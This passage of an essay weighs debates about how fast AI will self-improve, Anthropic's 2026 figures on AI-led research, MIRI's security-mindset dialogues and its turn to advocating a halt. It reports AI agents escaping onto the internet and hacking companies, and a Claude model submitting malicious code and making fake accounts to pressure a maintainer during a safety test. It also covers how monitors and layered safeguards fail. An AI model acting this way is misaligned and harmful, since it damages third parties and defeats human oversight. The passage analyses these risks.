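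Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole develops AI, and that individual brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold, but not their computers. He guessed that progress might go only 50 times faster, since the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. By that guess, bottlenecks would remove 95% of the gain, so Chollet was right that they matter. But he was wrong to treat them as decisive, because a 50-fold speedup would still be an enormous change.

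Chollet's last major premise was that self-improving systems make only linear progress in practice. He pointed out that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed about recent science and blamed bureaucracy for its slow progress. The computer scientist Boaz Barak liked other parts of Chollet's essay but thought that science had been accelerating because its discoveries become tools for making more discoveries.

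Economic growth does refute the claim that such progress is always linear, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because his own 2013 report used steady economic growth as the argument for combustion. If Chollet is right about physics, that is evidence for a fizzle, since the world had far more physicists in the later period and they achieved no more. Yudkowsky may be right to blame bureaucracy, but he would need to show that a large organisation of AI systems could avoid it.

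### Christiano and the Olympiad odds

Paul Christiano accepted that AI would eventually transform the world, but expected a smoother transition. In the conversations of late 2021 he argued that giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and that many people do work on a problem when a lot of money is at stake. He therefore expected the last steps before transformative AI to happen in a crowded, well-funded field. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come from an area of research that few people had worked on.

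Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed EfficientZero as a test case. This program learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky suggested that such a leap, if real, falsified Christiano's view for modern AI. By one estimate, the best comparable program would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Christiano answered that few people were working on this benchmark, and he guessed that the previous two years had brought twofold and fourfold gains. On that guess, another fourfold gain was hardly a break in the trend.

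Yudkowsky had some reason to be frustrated, because "few people were working on it" can be used to explain away many jumps. But Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI, while Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event they clearly disagreed about. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly unpredictable, which made his view hard to prove wrong.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed. In early 2022, Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* their odds that an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

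In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI's model got the same score. Both failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, so Christiano's lower figure was closer to the outcome.

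Yudkowsky won. Both had expected AI to fail, but he had considered success twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour him by two to one at most. Christiano thought even this might be too large a change, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

The result is even weaker evidence on whether progress is smooth or sudden. Christiano had warned that it would not test his view of crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. He also said that a gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. But Google's systems had already scored 28 points in 2024, a silver-medal score, so the final step to gold was fairly small. That seems to fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's.

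The method changed more. In 2024 experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 a language model read the problems as written and finished within the contest's time limit. This favours Yudkowsky's view that a general design can replace specialised parts. But Google had given the model a collection of good solutions and some tips, so human knowledge still helped.

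### AI research by AI in 2025 and 2026

The Olympiad is also evidence about whether one lab can pull far ahead. Google and OpenAI published their results within days of each other, and Willison (2025) noted that they had solved the same five problems. This favours Hanson and Christiano over Yudkowsky, who had taken DeepMind's lead in Go as a sign of what one lab could do.

But a small gap between labs is reassuring only while progress is slow. A lab three months behind has about 60% of the leader's ability if abilities double every four months, but less than a thousandth if they double every week. The present gaps are therefore evidence against foom having begun, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over the research.

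The most detailed evidence on that comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

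Claude also leads a growing share of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of the task and people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

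Claude also supplied the ratings, so the exact figures may be somewhat off, but the rise is probably too large for rating errors to explain all of it. The rise supports Good and Yudkowsky over Chollet, who had written that AI would be no more able than any one person to develop an AI greater than itself.

Faster coding has not sped up research by nearly as much. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One would expect this from Chollet's bottlenecks, because someone still has to review the code, and experiments still need chips and electricity.

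None of these figures measures *k*. A company could work twice as fast because of AI and still find each improvement harder than the last. Estimating *k* would require knowing how much of each model's improvement came from using the previous model, and whether that contribution was growing with each generation.

Large gains have come without a complete self-improvement loop, as Yudkowsky predicted after AlphaGo Zero. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

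In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

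These gains came over months and several generations of models, which fits Christiano's view better than foom. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly, without a sudden jump. According to Anthropic, it now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But for the three Claude models Anthropic lists, task length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. It grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so these models show rapid growth but no further acceleration.

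People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to believe. The company tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. Because the company picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, only that newer models do better than older ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce good enough judgement for AI to direct research on its own. If they can, AI could direct its own improvement, and that would test the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano much better than a mathematics contest.

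## Security mindset and MIRI's strategy

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI should do no harm whether it took ten years or a millisecond to become superintelligent, so that its safety wouldn't depend on who was right about the speed. He took this way of thinking from computer security. It helps explain why MIRI spent so long on mathematics and later decided that nobody should build superintelligence.

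### From ant farms to AI

In *The Security Mindset*, security expert Schneier (2008) wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. As an example, he recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to fill in with an address, where the company would post them. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

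In MIRI's 2013 post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, Muehlhauser complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe kept asking how their solution would work instead of how it would fail. One proposal was an AI that only answers questions in text, choosing whichever answer it predicts will achieve the user's goal. A commenter, Viliam Bur, imagined a patient asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The AI causes this harm without any attacker, because its search for an answer that meets the stated goal finds one its designers hadn't thought of.

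Yudkowsky developed the idea in two dialogues of November 2017 between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, who can't see why security is so hard. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Ordinary testing with a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may. Coral adds that the search matters more than the attacker. An AI that searches a huge number of possible plans will also find strange ones, and will pick one if it scores best.

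### Hiding passwords and not storing them

Coral divides security thinking into two skills. The easier one, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder one is asking which of one's own assumptions might be false, and designing the system to rely on fewer assumptions.

Suppose a computer has to check users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that somebody will steal the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. The system is safe only if nobody can read that part of the disk. The programmer can also encrypt the file, but the key has to be on the machine too, because the computer needs it to check passwords. A thief who can read the hidden file can probably read the hidden key. Hiding seven keys would hardly help, because the trick that exposes the first will probably expose the others, and the extra code may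 contain the bug that lets the thief in.

Coral's solution is to store no passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and keeps only the result. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares it with the stored result. A thief who reads the whole file still has no password to type. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash, but she no longer relies on that protection.

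Yudkowsky took another example from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies used to send emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming any replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but a company that only used addresses it controlled would have avoided the problem without foreseeing it.

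Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the speed of AI improvement. He had once talked about measuring how quickly an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. He said the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. It should also use a new ability only after an operator has approved it, so that nobody has to notice trouble and press a button in time.

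If this rule worked, developers could ignore the dispute with Hanson and Christiano. But it replaces an assumption about speed with the assumption that developers can tell when an AI has gained an important ability, and they often can't. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of its Mythos model, which they rate as equal to a nation-state's. Anthropic then held the model back from the public, roughly as the rule requires, but the model already had the ability by then.

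### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people will trick the drones into handing out money, he replies that of course he won't program them to do that. Coral thinks the project is hopeless. Amber begs her to help anyway, arguing that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

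Coral replies that work on a project tends to multiply its odds of success rather than add percentage points to its chance of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Probability plotted against log-odds forms an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

A gain of 2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This raises a project's chance of success from 27% to about 73%, but raises a 0.1% chance to only about 0.7%. Coral puts Topaz's odds at a million to one against. She thinks tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but both figures round to 0.0%.

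The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the starting odds. To justify a million to one, Coral would have to be wrong about only one in a million founders who sounded like Topaz, and she has never met him. PayPal didn't expect fraud to be a serious problem when it started, but later owed much of its success to fighting it. If Topaz's chance were 5%, the same fivefold improvement in his odds would raise it to about 21%, and Amber would be right to ask for help.

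### Objections from security practice

Amber suspects hashing is a cleverer idea than encryption, not the product of a different skill. Coral admits that the boundary is fuzzy but thinks the deeper ideas are rarer either way. She also suspects many people can't learn to have them. Schneier thought the mindset was harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, but he was writing about a university course meant to teach it. One student in the course had noticed that a car dealership would hand over a car to anyone who gave the owner's last name.

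Yudkowsky offers little evidence that security mindset is an innate talent. His favourite sign of its absence is a website that requires capital letters and numbers in passwords, when he thinks it should measure a password's entropy, or unpredictability. That is harder than he makes it look, because entropy depends on how someone chose the password, and the website receives only the password.

A reader who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether lax security is a mistake. Banks lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a small part of their costs, and stricter precautions might cost more than they save. Another reader described a medical equipment company that became reasonably secure by sending a trusted employee to hacker conferences until he could judge whom to hire.

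Coral had already conceded part of this, agreeing that if a program can't destroy anything important, fixing bugs as they turn up is a better use of money. The question is then whether people could recover from a failure of advanced AI, as they can from fraud that a bank refunds. The comparison with computer security can't settle this, so MIRI has to rely on its background claims about superintelligence.

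*AI safety mindset* argues that an AI smarter than its designers may strain a design much as a hacker does, by finding ways to pursue its goal that they never foresaw. It grants that the tasks differ, and the comparison also seems weak because hackers want to break in, whereas developers train their models to be helpful. But events in 2026 support the argument. By Yudkowsky and colleagues' account, AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring and were hacking other companies by July. Whether or not those agents were hostile, they found weaknesses that the engineers had missed.

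### Layers of imperfect safeguards

AI companies mostly rely on several safeguards at once. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, use other AI systems to monitor it, and limit who can use its most dangerous abilities. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but one in ten does if the same attacks defeat every safeguard. A monitor that resembles the model it watches probably shares some of its blind spots, so the true figure is likely somewhere in between. Coral objects to the seven keys for this reason. She approves of extra defences, but only behind a main one that should hold by itself.

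She goes too far in saying that everything an attacker can reach must be robust. The operating system Qubes runs programs in separate compartments, so its security depends mainly on the small piece of software that keeps them apart. AI companies can isolate their agents in a similar way, but then much depends on people keeping the isolation in place. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The incident is therefore good evidence that one shouldn't assume such protections are in place, though it reveals little about how well they work.

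Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the one-way hash. At the end of the first dialogue, Yudkowsky tried to write the kind of statement he wanted, which was that a given training method could produce only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admitted that even this wasn't precise enough.

### Why MIRI bet on research

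MIRI spent most of its history looking for a solution of that kind. In 2013 Muehlhauser wanted to know whether it made sense to start so early. Scott Aaronson had asked how anyone should act on the danger when people knew so little about AI. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) was an attempt to make Aaronson's objection as strong as possible, and Jonah Sinick searched history for cases of people planning decades ahead.

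MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) gives Sinick's first results. He expected *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 study, to be full of failed predictions of doom. Instead he found a careful claim that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Svante Arrhenius is a more awkward case for MIRI, because he understood the mechanism of a danger early but gave bad advice about it. More than a century ago he derived an equation for how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and scientists still use it. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to do good. Anyone who had acted on his advice would have burned more coal.

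Sinick also looked at how governments had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six ways a past case could resemble AGI, such as an unpredictable threat, little experience of it, and a need for countries to cooperate. Climate change was a weak match, partly because its worst effects would fall on poor countries rather than on the policy-makers. Smallpox eradication was little better, since the disease had been around for millennia.

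The closest match was the financial crisis of 2008. Many powerful people failed to prevent it even though it hurt them. Officials ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI. But MIRI drew no confident conclusion. Sinick had relied mainly on one book about the crisis and had only glanced at the most encouraging case, the international response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

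Research on AI safety had some precedents. MIRI (2014) pointed out that security researchers had successfully studied covert channels, which are hidden ways of leaking information from a computer, decades before anyone saw them in use. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, a MIRI participant said that year's move from strategy to technical research was largely because MIRI needed to start making technical progress.

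The conversation also contains a very good forecast that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, quite unlike anything people would design with safety in mind. MIRI nevertheless worked mostly on the mathematics of idealised agents. If the forecast was right, that work could help only if it led to something that also applied to the kluge or developers were willing to start again with a safer design.

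### From secrecy to a halt

In its 2017 update, MIRI reported that its senior staff had raised their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2035. It began hiring engineers to try new approaches. In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. He feared that some results would help others build AGI sooner, and he wanted researchers to follow ideas without worrying whether they were safe to publish.

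A MIRI planning study had found in 2013 that concealing a discovery rarely delays progress for long. Secrecy also fits badly with the second dialogue, in which Coral praises security experts for working together to break new ideas. Few people outside MIRI could test its secret work this way.

By 2021 the new research had not worked out, and Yudkowsky was openly pessimistic. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced, only partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so doubling the odds counted the same whether the chance of survival was tiny or good. Coral had used the logistic curve, which relates log-odds to probability, to argue for abandoning hopeless projects in search of better ones. Humanity has no other project to move to, so Yudkowsky took the curve as a reason to keep working.

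Another response to a hopeless project is to stop it. In *TIME* in March 2023, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking the chips and willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Soon afterwards, MIRI reorganised around policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. MIRI now says that its earlier efforts failed.

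robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, complained that from 2013 to 2023 people who feared dangerous AI had tried to prevent it by researching how to build AI, when they could have asked governments to make it illegal. That is a little unfair to the MIRI of 2013, since it would have been hard to say then what exactly a law should forbid. But MIRI could have started much sooner on the question of how countries would check that their rivals had stopped.

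In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research leading towards superintelligence. People could still use today's safe applications. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

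Coral would probably worry about the limit on training. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, as they recently have, a training run will need only a twenty-seventh as much computing power after three years. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a few people with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre.

Aaron Scher's endorsed statement from autumn 2026 opens by noting that MIRI has warned of extinction for more than two decades, while the policy world only recently became aware of the danger.

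### Governments and the case against a halt

By then governments had begun to respond. The United States and China started a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. MIRI also compiled Chinese statements made since 2017 that it reads as showing a willingness to engage.

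No government had imposed a halt by December 2026. MIRI was right in 2024 that diplomacy had better prospects than most people assumed, but so far there have been talks and no treaty. The comparison with 2008 has also held up fairly well, since much of the movement came after agents had escaped and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly resigned, rather than in response to two decades of warnings.

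MIRI is now trying to win over the public with a video campaign that it plans to show in cinemas. rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Most viewers already think extinction is bad, so they need to hear how AI would cause it.

Some critics think the link is weak. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could refute the stories Yudkowsky and Soares tell. This is partly fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from systems that don't exist yet, and good behaviour by today's models wouldn't change their minds much. But a prediction that is hard to test in advance can still be true, and nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

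wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably become permanent. In this view, rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum, and investors who had fled would be slow to return. Never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably accept this. MIRI puts it far higher, and if MIRI is right, a pause that is hard to reverse is an advantage.

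Other critics want a halt but disagree about how to get one. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes focusing on persuading companies to stop unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop, and then ask others to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could pause first, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. The company wouldn't need to guess what its rivals would do, much as Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to guess how fast an AI would improve. It would still have to decide whether they had really paused, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.
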